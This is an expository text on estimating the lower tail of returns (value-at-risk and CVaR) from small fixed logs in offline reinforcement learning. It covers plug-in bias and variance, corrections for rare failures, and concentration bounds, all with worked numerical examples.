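# Estimating the Lower Tail of Returns from Sparse Logged Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning

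## Returns, tails and fixed logs: what is being estimated

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions from numerical rewards. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot try out decisions and must learn only from a record of decisions that another person or program made. Most research in the field is about doing well on average. A smaller, risk-averse part is about avoiding the worst outcomes, which are usually rare, so a record that is ample for estimating an average may contain only a handful of them. How much one can infer from so few cases is a statistical question that comes before the choice of algorithm.

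### Episodes, policies and returns

The interaction runs in steps. At each step the agent observes a state and takes an action; the environment responds with a reward and a next state, usually with some randomness in both. A policy is the rule that picks the actions: it assigns a probability to every action in every state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return of the episode, Z, is its total reward,

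Z = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; with γ = 1, the return is a plain sum of rewards. Higher returns are better. Even under a fixed policy, the return varies from run to run because actions, state transitions and rewards can all be random, as Rowland, Munos and colleagues note in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2024). A policy therefore has a distribution of returns. Ordinary reinforcement learning judges a policy by the mean of that distribution, and risk-averse reinforcement learning by its lower end.

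An online learner repeatedly runs a policy and uses the results to change it. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with the offline setting, where a behaviour policy collects the data once, before training, and the new policy runs only after training has ended. Offline learning is useful because collecting new data is expensive in robotics, education and healthcare, and can be dangerous in healthcare or autonomous driving.

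A fixed log limits estimates of the lower tail more than estimates of the mean. An online learner that is unsure about a rare failure can try to return to the situation where it began and observe many more outcomes. An offline learner with five logged failures has only those five to learn from. When a failure means a crash or a harmed patient, collecting more of them is also undesirable.

*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current formal version of the problem. The learner has only K recorded episodes and does not know the behaviour policy. It may have to use the episodes to evaluate another given policy or to find a good one. The policy it evaluates or looks for is the target policy.

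### The low quantile and CVaR

The tail level α is the fraction of worst outcomes of interest. The low quantile, known in finance as value-at-risk (VaR), is the smallest number z such that at least a fraction α of returns are z or lower. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. It equals the mean return at α = 1 and approaches the worst possible return as α shrinks towards zero.

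Suppose ten episodes have returns of 2, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10, and α = 20%. The worst fifth consists of the 2 and the 5, so the low quantile is 5 and the CVaR is their average, 3.5. The mean of all ten returns is 7.1. If the 2 were −100 instead, the low quantile would still be 5, but the CVaR would fall to −47.5.

Whether that sensitivity is useful depends on the data. In *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) point out that in finance, VaR ignores everything beyond the quantile, which can hide enormous losses but also makes its estimates statistically more stable. CVaR gives an adequate picture of the extremes only if they are estimated correctly, which is hard to do from a log with only a few failures.

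CVaR has one wrinkle that matters a good deal for data where many episodes share the same return. Set α = 25% in the sample above, and the worst quarter of ten episodes is two and a half episodes. CVaR then takes the 2, the 5 and half of the 6:

(2 + 5 + 3) / 2.5 = 4

The low quantile is now 6. Averaging every return at or below it would give 4.33, which is the wrong answer because CVaR does not always equal the average of the returns up to the quantile. Sarykalin et al. note that the calculation may have to split an atom, which is a single value with positive probability.

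A formula takes care of the splitting automatically:

CVaR = max over b of { b − E[(b − Z)⁺] / α }

Here E is the expected value, and (b − Z)⁺ is the amount by which the return Z falls below the threshold b, or zero if the return reaches b. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, introduced this formula for financial losses, so their version takes a minimum instead of a maximum, and a 99% confidence level in their version corresponds to a 1% tail level here. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, define CVaR for returns by the form above.

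To see why it works, raise b by a small amount. The first term gains that amount. The second term costs the same amount multiplied by the fraction of returns below b and divided by α. So raising b pays as long as fewer than α of the returns lie below it, and the climb stops at the low quantile. On the ten-number sample with α = 20%:

| Threshold b | Average shortfall | b − shortfall / α |
|---|---|---|
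| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 3 |

The maximum is 3.5, as before. Every b from 5 to 6 attains it, since exactly a fifth of the returns lie below any threshold between those values. The low quantile is 5, the left end of this range. Another advantage of the formula is that, apart from the search over b, it contains only an ordinary expectation, which we can replace with an average over the logged episodes. The result is the plug-in estimate, the quantity computed as if the observed sample were the true distribution.

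### Risk applied once, or at every step

So far CVaR looks at one number per episode, the total return. This is static CVaR. The alternative, iterated CVaR (also "dynamic" or "nested"), applies the measure again at each step. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, define it by working backwards from the end of the episode. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the CVaR, over the possible next states, of the value from there on:

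Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + CVaR over s′ of V(s′)

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, and V(s′) the value of continuing from s′ under the policy.

Static and iterated CVaR can disagree on the same environment. Rigter gives a small example in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), restated here with returns instead of costs. There are two random moves in a row, each A or B with probability one half, and the four possible endings are equally likely. Two A's give a return of −4, one other ending gives −2, and the remaining two are better. At α = 50%, static CVaR averages the worst two endings and equals −3. Iterated CVaR starts from the second move. After a first A, the worst half of the outcomes is another A, worth −4. After a first B, no outcome is worse than −2. The worst half at the first move is therefore A, so iterated CVaR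 equals −4.

In that example, the iterated measure took the worst half of the worst half, so it depended on a quarter of the episodes. At α = 1%, two random moves can leave it depending on one episode in 10,000. Rigter describes iterated CVaR as potentially much more conservative than static CVaR and harder to interpret. A small log is a further reason to be wary of it, because the log may contain few or none of the episodes that determine its value.

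Iterated CVaR nevertheless has the advantage of being time-consistent. Informally, as *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) defines the term, if one prospect is certain to look no better than another tomorrow, it looks no better today. Static CVaR can break this rule, so a plan that was best at the start may no longer look best partway through. For the same reason, static CVaR generally has no step-by-step recursion on the state alone. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) makes this point, but still judges static CVaR closer to how people understand risk in practice. The usual remedy is to fix b in the formula above, treat it as a budget, and subtract each reward from it as the episode proceeds. An optimal policy then needs only the state and the remaining budget as inputs.

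Du and colleagues recommend the static measure where a bad outcome costs more but is not fatal, as in finance, and the iterated measure for clinical treatment or unmanned helicopters. This advice covers which measure a designer should want, but not whether the data are sufficient to estimate it. The catastrophes that motivate the iterated measure presumably appear least often in a careful operator's log.

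### Critics, quantiles and bootstrapping

If the target policy is new, perhaps no logged episode followed it from start to finish, and there are no returns to average. Most methods therefore train a critic, a function that predicts the future return from a state and an action. The classical critic predicts the mean and relies on Bellman's equation: the expected return now equals the expected reward plus γ times the expected return from the next state and action. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, drop the expectations and work with the distributional form,

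Z(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Z(S′, A′) in distribution,

where Z(s, a) is the random return after taking action a in state s, and S′ and A′ are the random next state and action. "In distribution" means that the two sides have the same probabilities; they need not match run by run. The equation combines a random reward, a random next state and action, and the random return from there on.

Bellemare and colleagues stress that this distribution describes the randomness of the interaction, not uncertainty about the environment. The distinction is easy to lose in practice because a critic can output a 1% quantile as a single number that doesn't indicate whether the training data contained five failures or five million.

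A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so it needs a summary. An earlier algorithm fixed a set of return values and learned a probability for each. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) instead fixes the probabilities and learns the values. Its quantile critic keeps m values for every state and action, each with weight 1/m. The i-th value should converge to the quantile of level (2i − 1)/(2m), the middle of the i-th of m equal slices of probability. With m = 10, the levels are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Averaging the quantiles whose levels lie below α gives an estimate of the CVaR. O-RAAC, the offline learner introduced in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021), uses such a tail average to choose its actions.

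Training adjusts each stored value slightly with each new sample of the return. For a quantile of level τ, a sample below the stored value lowers it by (1 − τ) times the step size, and a sample at or above it raises it by τ times the step size. These changes cancel on average when a fraction τ of the samples fall below the stored value. At the 1% level, one low return moves the estimate down as far as 99 higher ones move it up. This asymmetry is correct, but it makes the estimate very sensitive to each low return.

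One way to sample the return is to wait until an episode ends and add up its rewards. The other is bootstrapping, in which the critic adds one logged reward to γ times its own prediction at the next state. For a critic that estimates mean returns, Rowland and colleagues note that the bootstrapped target is generally biased, because the prediction at the next state is not yet right, but that it often varies less than a full return and requires only single transitions. Because it needs only single transitions, an offline learner can use it to evaluate a policy that nobody has ever run.

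In statistics, bootstrapping means repeatedly sampling a data set with replacement to gauge how much an estimate would vary. A critic's bootstrapping involves no resampling and gives no error bar.

### A log with five failures

For example, a log might contain 1,000 episodes from one behaviour policy, of which 995 succeed with return 1 and 5 fail with return 0. With α = 1%, the tail holds ten episodes, the five failures and any five successes, so the plug-in CVaR is 0.5. The plug-in low quantile is 1, because only 0.5% of the returns lie below 1, and it would also be 1 if there were no failures. Unlike the ten-number sample, this log has no intermediate values. A near miss and an easy success both have return 1, so the successes' returns don't show how close any of them came to failing.

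An estimate from such a log can be wrong simply because the log contains few failures. Suppose the behaviour policy is the policy of interest and its true failure rate is 5 in 1,000. Another thousand episodes could easily contain two failures, or nine, by chance alone.

A log collected by another policy creates a separate problem that a large count would not fix. The target policy may avoid the one situation that produced all five failures, or it may rely on an action that the behaviour policy hardly ever took. Wang, Lyu and their co-authors measure this mismatch with a coverage coefficient, C*, the largest ratio, over all states, actions and steps, of the best policy's visit frequency to the behaviour policy's. If the best policy reaches a state-action pair at a given step in 30% of its episodes and the behaviour policy does so in 0.3%, C* is at least 100, and the log of 1,000 episodes contains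 about three such visits. Three visits without a failure provide very little evidence about a 1% risk.

The critic can also pass errors from one prediction to another. If every failure happens at the last of fifty steps, only the predictions near the end are trained directly on the zeros. Each earlier prediction is trained on the one after it, so the estimate at the starting state depends on the whole chain. Armengol Urpí and colleagues point out that, in the offline setting, the critic evaluates actions with little or no data behind them, and the Bellman equation spreads the mistakes to other states. Summarising the distribution with quantiles also loses detail. A critic with ten quantiles has none below the 5% level, and one with a hundred has a single value, at 0.5%, for the entire 1% tail. Another 100,000 episodes from the same behaviour policy would supply several hundred failures but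 would not change C* or the number of quantiles.

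## Averaging the worst logged returns: bias and variance with a handful of failures

The simplest version of the problem has no change of policy and no critic. Suppose the policy of interest produced every episode in the log, the episodes are independent, and each return is 1 for success or 0 for failure. The only unknown is then the failure probability p, and the number of failures k among the n episodes contains all the log's evidence about p.

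### From a count of failures to a CVaR

If p is below α, the worst fraction α of outcomes contains every failure, and successes fill the rest. The failures contribute 0 to the total and the successes contribute α − p, so the average is (α − p)/α. If p is α or more, the worst fraction consists entirely of failures and the average is 0. In one line:

CVaR = max(0, 1 − p/α)

The plug-in estimate puts the observed failure rate k/n in place of p:

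estimated CVaR = max(0, 1 − k/(αn))

*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives the same rule for losses of any size. If at least a fraction 1 − α of the observed losses are zero, the estimated CVaR is the sum of all observed losses divided by αn. Here the loss is 1 minus the return, and the losses add up to k.

The running log has 1,000 episodes, but its effective sample size for estimating a 1% CVaR is αn, or 10. The rule again gives 0.5, and each additional failure lowers the estimate by 1/(αn), or 0.1. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026), which studies how far one person's record can shift a CVaR estimate, also finds that each observation in the tail has a weight of order 1/(αn).

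The count k has a binomial distribution with variance np(1 − p). If p is truly 0.5%, its standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.005 × 0.995) ≈ 2.23

and dividing by 10 gives a standard deviation of about 0.22 for the estimated CVaR. The true value is 0.5, yet about half of all such logs would give an estimate of 0.3 or lower, or 0.7 or higher. The same data pin down the mean return to within about 0.002. Dividing by α makes the noise a hundred times larger. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 would take about 20,000 episodes, with about a hundred failures among them.

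For returns that can take many values, the large-sample variance of the plug-in CVaR is the variance of the shortfall (b − Z)⁺ divided by α²n, where b is the true low quantile. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) bounds this by 1/(4α²n) when the shortfall lies between 0 and 1. On the running log, that bound allows a standard deviation of 1.6, more than the whole range of returns. Because at most a fraction α of returns lie below b, the variance also has a sharper bound of 1/(αn), which limits the standard deviation to 0.32.

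### Why the estimate is too high on average

The estimate is also biased, and the direction of the bias follows from the formula for CVaR, the maximum over thresholds b of { b − E[(b − Z)⁺] / α }. For a fixed b, the expression in braces is linear in the distribution of returns, so its value for an equal mixture of two distributions is the average of its values for the two. CVaR is the maximum of these linear functions over b, so it is convex in the distribution. The CVaR of the mixture is therefore at most the average of the two CVaRs, because the mixture must use a single b while each distribution can use its own best b.

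Jensen's inequality says that a convex function, averaged over random inputs, is at least as large as the function of the average input. The random input here is the distribution observed in the log. Its average over many possible logs is the true distribution, because the expected share of each outcome equals its probability. Therefore

average of the plug-in CVaR ≥ true CVaR

When higher returns are better, the plug-in estimate is too optimistic on average. The argument assumes that all episodes have the same distribution, but not that they are independent. In *Quantifying and Correcting the Bias in Estimated Risk Measures*, Kim and Hardy (2007) reach the same conclusion for insurance losses, using a known bound on averages of the largest observations instead.

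The optimism comes from choosing b on the same data that we then average. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* points out that the formula is an ordinary sample mean at any fixed threshold and is unbiased at the true best one. In the success/failure case, the expression in braces is b(1 − k/(αn)) for b between 0 and 1, so the best b is 1 when k is below αn and 0 when k is above it. Keeping b at 1 would remove the bias for any p up to α, but a log with 14 failures would then have an estimated CVaR of −0.4, below the worst possible return. The maximum replaces that impossible value with 0, which raises the estimates from unlucky logs without lowering those from lucky ones.

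How much this matters depends on how often the count goes past αn. For 1,000 episodes and α = 1%, the binomial distribution gives:

| True failure rate p | True CVaR | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.14 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.502 | 0.22 |
| 0.8% | 0.2 | 0.242 | 0.22 |
| 1.0% | 0 | 0.124 | 0.17 |
| 1.5% | 0 | 0.013 | 0.06 |

The bias is negligible when p is well below α and largest when the two are equal. With p = α = 1% and only 100 episodes, the estimate is 1 if the log contains no failures and 0 otherwise. The log contains no failures with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, so the estimate averages about 0.37, while the true value is 0. The bias shrinks roughly as 0.4/√(αn), to 0.12 with 1,000 episodes and 0.04 with 10,000.

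If the true failure rate in the running example is near 0.5%, the bias of 0.002 hardly matters compared with the standard deviation of 0.22. But we can't be sure from the log that the rate is that low, because at a true rate of 1%, about 7% of logs would contain five failures or fewer.

*Bounds for the bias of the empirical CTE* (2010), which uses another name for CVaR, states that no formula can remove the bias entirely without assumptions about the form of the distribution. Success/failure returns give a short proof. Whatever rule turns k into an estimate, the average estimate is a polynomial in p. The true CVaR has a corner at p = α, which a polynomial can't have, so the two can't be equal for every p.

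### Graded returns and thin tails

Many tasks have returns that vary continuously, and near misses then carry some information. Let f be the probability density of returns at the low quantile, meaning roughly how thickly the returns are packed there. The share of logged returns below the true low quantile varies around α with variance α(1 − α)/n. An error in that share becomes an error in the return when we multiply it by the slope of the quantile function. Bartl and Eckstein (2026), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of the Expected Shortfall Risk*, note that this slope is 1/f. In large samples, therefore,

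variance of the estimated low quantile ≈ α(1 − α) / (n f²)

The numerator of the variance, α(1 − α), shrinks with α, but the squared density f² in the denominator typically shrinks faster in the tail. With 1,000 logged episodes and normally distributed returns with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.04 for the median, 0.12 for the 1% quantile and 0.30 for the 0.1% quantile. Neighbouring returns lie far apart in a sparse tail, so one or two extra bad episodes can move the estimate a long way. Halving the density doubles the standard deviation, which takes four times as many episodes to offset.

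None of this applies to the success/failure log, because its returns have no density. Its estimated 1% quantile can only be 0 or 1, and it switches from 1 to 0 at the tenth failure. If the true failure rate were 0.9%, the true 1% quantile would be 1, but about 41% of logs would give an estimate of 0.

An estimate of a low quantile can be biased in either direction, depending on which value in the sorted sample is used. Kim and Hardy used 200 simulated losses from a heavy-tailed distribution to estimate the loss that only 1% of outcomes exceed. One of two adjacent values in the sorted sample was 5.9% too low on average, and the other was 11.9% too high. A similar bias can arise inside a critic. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Bridge Critics*, Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use sample quantiles of generated returns as training targets. They warn that these quantiles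 are biased, though the bias shrinks as the number of generated returns grows. A program can generate more returns to reduce this bias, but it cannot generate more logged failures.

For CVaR, the size of the bias was long unknown even though its sign was not. Gribkova, Su and Wang (2026), in *Asymptotic Expansion and Bounds for the Bias of Empirical Tail Value-at-Risk*, derive its leading term, which for returns is

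bias ≈ (1 − α) / (2nf)

In the normal example with α = 1%, this comes to about 0.019, while the standard deviation of the estimated CVaR is about 0.145. A rarer tail level or a heavier tail usually lowers f and so increases the bias. When the density is positive, the bias falls in proportion to 1/n, much faster than the 1/√n rate in the success/failure case at p = α. A second result in the paper covers quantile functions steeper than a density allows. Its bound approaches the 1/√n rate as the quantile function gets closer to a jump.

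Gribkova and colleagues also find that when αn is not a whole number, giving the last episode a fractional weight, as CVaR requires, produces less bias than counting it in full.

Their formula is hard to use because f is itself a property of the tail. In simulations with a known density, the formula tracked the exact bias closely, with a minor gap at 100 observations. When they estimated the density from 100 or 300 observations, the formula could be far off. With plenty of data, the bias may be too small to matter. On 2,167 Danish fire-insurance losses, the average of the worst 5% was about 24 million kroner, and the estimated bias was about 0.1 million, or 0.4%.

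One way to correct the bias is the bootstrap, which involves resampling the log many times, recomputing the estimate on each artificial log, and subtracting the average shift from the original estimate. Kim and Hardy tried this on the simulated cost of a financial guarantee, with 200 outcomes and a 5% tail. Before correction, the CVaR estimate had a bias of 2.7% of the true value and a standard deviation of 16.9%. The correction removed the bias but raised the standard deviation to 17.3%, so the overall error got slightly worse. For the 1% tail quantile, one version of the correction raised the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and noise, from 18.8% to 23.9%, and Kim and Hardy advise against correcting tail quantiles this way. Resampling can also get the sign of the bias wrong, and on the fire data Gribkova and colleagues sometimes obtained a bias in the direction that theory rules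 out.

Bartl and Eckstein address the noise instead, because a single extreme observation can badly distort the plug-in CVaR when tails are heavy. Their estimator divides the data into blocks, computes a CVaR for each, and clips the full-sample estimate to a range near the middle of the block estimates. In a simulation of a million samples, each with 3,250 losses, at a 10% tail level, 13,637 of the plug-in estimates were off by more than 1, compared with 1,568 of the clipped estimates.

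This is unlikely to help with only a handful of failures. With the paper's constants, the guarantee requires at least 5,040/α observations, or 504,000 episodes at α = 1%, although Bartl and Eckstein believe that considerably better constants are possible. Clipping also raises an estimate that one extreme return has lowered. That may be sensible protection against a freak observation or a corrupted record in finance, but in a robot's log the extreme return may come from the one crash that matters.

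### Pitera and Schmidt's correction

An estimate of risk can be right on average and still be a poor safety margin. A bank estimates its risk from past data, sets aside that much capital, and then finds out whether it covers the next loss. With this use in mind, *Unbiased Estimation of Risk* (Pitera and Schmidt, 2016) defines an estimator as unbiased if the position plus the estimated capital has zero risk, counting the randomness of both the past data and the next outcome. The usual statistical definition requires only that the average estimate equal the true value.

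For a low quantile of returns, their condition is that a new return should fall below the estimated quantile with probability α. An estimate that is right on average does not achieve this, because returns usually become more common as one moves up from the bad end. Setting the quantile a little too high therefore raises the probability of falling below it more than setting it too low by the same amount lowers that probability, so the errors do not cancel.

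When returns are normally distributed, Pitera and Schmidt have an exact correction. The plug-in method computes the sample mean x̄ and standard deviation s, and estimates the low quantile as

x̄ + s · z(α)

where z(α) is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution. The corrected version is

x̄ + s · √(1 + 1/n) · t(α)

where t(α) is the corresponding quantile of Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The t-distribution has heavier tails, which allow for the error in s, and the square root allows for the error in x̄. At α = 1%, the plug-in estimate lies 2.33 sample standard deviations below the mean. The corrected one lies 2.43 below it with 50 observations and 2.96 below it with ten.

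The test used 4,000 daily returns of the NASDAQ-100 stock index, split into blocks of 50 days. Each block supplied an estimate of the 5% quantile, and returns in the next block that fell below it counted as breaches. A perfect method would produce about 198 breaches in total. The same test was then run on simulated normal returns with the same mean and variance.

| Estimate of the 5% quantile | Breaches, NASDAQ-100 | Breaches, simulated |
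|---|---|---|
| Sample quantile | 272 (6.9%) | 253 (6.4%) |
| Normal plug-in | 241 (6.1%) | 221 (5.6%) |
| Normal, corrected | 217 (5.5%) | 197 (5.0%) |

The correction meets the target when returns are normally distributed but removes only part of the excess when they are not. It did less well on 25 American stock portfolios, where an average of 6.7% of returns breached the corrected estimate and 7.3% breached the sample quantile. The correction accounts for uncertainty in the two fitted parameters, but not for a wrong choice of distribution.

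Rarer tail levels make the plug-in method worse. In Pitera and Schmidt (2020), *Estimating and Backtesting Risk Under Heavy Tails*, the 1% quantile estimated from 250 simulated normal returns was breached about 1.35% of the time, a third more often than intended. Banking rules treat five or more breaches in 250 days as a warning sign. This estimate would trigger that warning about 25% of the time, compared with about 10% for a correct 1% estimate.

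The later paper also extends the correction to heavy-tailed distributions, for which no exact formula is available. The procedure fits a family of distributions to the data, simulates many samples of the same size from the fitted distribution, and refits the family to each. It then stretches the fitted scale by the factor that brings the simulated risk, after adding the estimated capital, as close to zero as possible. In one experiment with samples of 50 tail losses and a 5% target, the sample quantile failed 6.6% of the time, the fitted plug-in 6.0% and the corrected version 5.2%. To make the method stable with so little data, Pitera and Schmidt switched off the correction whenever the plug-in estimate was already in the highest tenth.

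Their CVaR results show how much the two definitions of bias can differ. The true average tail loss was 6.70 and the fitted plug-in averaged 6.73, so it had almost no bias in the ordinary sense. Yet capital set by that estimate was too small to cover the worst 7.8% of outcomes taken together, when the target was 5%. The correction reduced this to 5.7% by raising the average estimate to 7.66, well above the true value. The corrected estimate is reasonable for setting a safety margin before the next episode, but the uncorrected one is better for estimating the CVaR itself. Neither provides an interval around the estimate, and comparing many policies on noisy estimates adds a separate optimistic bias.

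### When the log contains no failure

All these corrections use what is in the data. The probability that n independent episodes contain no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If episodes fail independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)^n. With 1,000 episodes, this chance is 0.7% if p is 0.5%, but 37% if p is 0.1%. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So zero failures in n episodes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 3/n.

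A clean log of 1,000 episodes is thus consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. The plug-in CVaR at α = 1% is 1, but the true value could be as low as 0.7. After 100 clean episodes, the failure rate could be as high as 3%, and the CVaR could be anything from 0 to 1. Excluding the worst possible CVaR takes about 3/α clean episodes, or 300 at the 1% level.

Resampling doesn't help when the log contains no failures. Every artificial log drawn from 1,000 successes contains 1,000 successes, so the estimated bias and standard deviation are both zero. Resampling is also unreliable when the log does contain failures. A log with ten failures has a plug-in CVaR of 0, and the resampling correction would lower it to about −0.12, which is impossible when every return is zero or one. Kim and Hardy point out more generally that resampling cannot remove the sampling error of the original data, especially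 where tail events are rare.

An unseen outcome matters more if it is more severe than anything in the log. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.5%, and one episode in 10,000 ends in a catastrophe with a return of −100 instead of a success. The catastrophe takes up a hundredth of the 1% tail and lowers the true CVaR from 0.5 to −0.51. About 90% of logs with 1,000 episodes would not include it. On such a log, any formula that uses only the logged returns must produce the same estimate whether or not the catastrophe is possible.

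Pitera and Schmidt's method can account for unseen outcomes only because the analyst first chooses a family of distributions. A normal distribution fitted to harmless returns assigns some probability to terrible ones, but its tail depends on the spread of returns in ordinary episodes. To simplify the mathematics, the 2016 paper also assumes that all candidate distributions agree on which events have probability zero. The method therefore can't address whether a particular failure is possible at all, which is uncertain when the log contains no failures.

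Suppose returns are continuous and the next episode comes from the same distribution as the 1,000 logged episodes and is independent of them. Its return is then equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001, so the chance that it will be worse than every logged return is 1 in 1,001. This result does not require assuming a family of distributions for the tail, but it also does not limit how much worse the return could be.

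## Confidence bounds on CVaR from a fixed sample

A confidence bound is a rule that turns a log into a limit on an unknown quantity. At 95% confidence, the limit is correct for at least 95% of the logs that the same policy could have produced. For success/failure returns, the binomial distribution gives exact limits on the true failure rate p. The running log has five failures in 1,000 episodes. If p were 1.16%, only 2.5% of such logs would contain five failures or fewer, and if p were 0.16%, only 2.5% would contain five or more. The exact 95% interval for p is therefore 0.16% to 1.16%. Because CVaR is max(0, 1 − p/α), the corresponding interval for the policy's 1% CVaR is 0 to 0.84.

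The lower limit on CVaR matters most for safety. An analyst who wants only that limit can put the whole 5% risk of error on one side. The largest plausible failure rate is then 1.05%, which still allows a CVaR of 0. With six failures in 1,200 episodes, that rate would be just low enough to rule out a CVaR of 0.

Counting also works for graded returns that cannot fall below zero. Choose a threshold b before looking at the log, and treat every return below b as if it were 0. The formula for CVaR then gives

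CVaR ≥ b · (1 − P(Z < b)/α)

and the binomial distribution limits P(Z < b). This ignores how far each return falls below b. The published bounds use the returns themselves, but their constants are larger.

In the formulas below, C is the true CVaR, Ĉ is the plug-in estimate, n is the number of independent episodes, and δ is the probability that a bound fails. R is the difference between the best and worst possible returns, which is 1 in the running log. Most of the papers work with losses, so their upper bounds appear here as lower bounds on C.

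### A band around the whole distribution

One approach is to limit the error in the entire distribution and then find the worst CVaR that this error allows. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality does the first part. For any return z, compare the share of logged returns at or below z with the true probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, for δ up to 0.5, the true probability exceeds the logged share by at most

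ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

at every z simultaneously. The inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, built CVaR bounds from this band. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, rewrote them in a form that is easier to interpret. The worst distribution within the band moves a probability of ε from the best returns to the worst possible return, z_min. The tail then consists of that probability and the worst α − ε of the log:

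C ≥ (ε/α) · z_min + (1 − ε/α) · Ĉ(α − ε)

Here Ĉ(α − ε) is the plug-in CVaR at the smaller tail level. If ε ≥ α, the whole tail is at z_min, so the limit is the worst possible return.

With 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, ε is 0.039, almost four times α, so the lower limit on the CVaR is 0 even if every episode succeeds. Without failures, this limit rises above 0 only when ε falls below 1%, at about 15,000 episodes, whereas a limit based on the exact count of failures needs only about 300. If 0.5% of the observed episodes fail, the limit based on ε stays at 0 until about 60,000 episodes.

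The band is much wider than necessary in the tail because its width is the same at every return and must be large enough for the median. With 1,000 episodes, the share of logged returns below the true median has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for the share below the true 1% quantile.

The lower limit depends on z_min, the worst possible return, but not on the best possible return. The original paper contained a statement that, in terms of returns, made the limit independent of the worst possible return instead. Thomas (2020) corrected this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, along with a definition that used a quantile from the wrong end of the distribution. No finite lower limit can be valid without a floor on returns or some other assumption about the tail, because a rare catastrophe of any size may be missing from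 the log.

The same two steps work with other measures of distribution error. The Wasserstein distance W1 is the area between two cumulative distribution curves, or equivalently the smallest average distance that returns must move to turn one distribution into the other. Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, prove that for any two distributions,

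|CVaR difference| ≤ W1/α

Multiplying the formula for CVaR by α gives αC = max over b of { αb − E[(b − Z)⁺] }. Moving a return by some distance changes its shortfall (b − Z)⁺ by at most that distance. For each b, the expression in braces therefore changes by at most W1, and so does the maximum. Dividing by α shows that CVaR changes by at most W1/α.

For two success/failure distributions, W1 is the difference between their failure rates. Five extra failures per 1,000 episodes give W1 = 0.005, so the inequality allows the 1% CVaR to change by up to 0.5. The CVaR changes by exactly that amount when both failure rates are at most 1%. The inequality is loose when the errors lie outside the lower tail. If half of all episodes are ordinary successes whose returns are off by 0.1, W1 is 0.05 and the allowed change is 5, but the 1% CVaR may not have changed. Because the inequality holds for any two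 distributions, it also applies to a critic's approximation of the return distribution.

### Using the small variance of rare events

A confidence bound that uses the small variance of rare events needs far less data. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the threshold b is the true α-quantile, the shortfall below b is positive in at most a fraction α of episodes and never exceeds 1, so its variance is at most α.

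Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, uses only the range of the values. With probability at least 1 − e^(−λ), the average shortfall is off by at most √(λ/(2n)) in a given direction. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance, and its limit is √(2αλ/n) + 2λ/(3n). CVaR divides the average shortfall by α, so the two limits become

Hoeffding: (1/α) · √(λ/(2n))

Bernstein: √(2λ/(αn)) + 2λ/(3αn)

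For a fixed accuracy, the number of episodes needed grows as 1/α² under Hoeffding's inequality and as 1/α under Bernstein's. Going from a 1% tail to a 0.1% tail takes a hundred times as many episodes under Hoeffding's inequality and ten times as many under Bernstein's.

This argument already limits how far Ĉ can fall below C, because Ĉ is the maximum over all thresholds and is therefore at least as high as the estimate at the true quantile. A safety guarantee requires a limit on how far Ĉ can rise above C, which is harder to prove because the maximum may occur at a threshold where the logged data make the estimate too high.

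Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, gave an early pair of bounds for returns with a known range and a continuous distribution. Each holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

C ≥ Ĉ − R · √(5 ln(3/δ)/(αn))

C ≤ Ĉ + (R/α) · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The lower limit has the better dependence on α. On the running log, however, it subtracts 1.43 from an estimate of 0.5, and the upper limit adds 3.87. Neither narrows the range from 0 to 1. (Continuity is not a real obstacle here, because adding a tiny random number to each return makes the distribution continuous and hardly changes the CVaR.)

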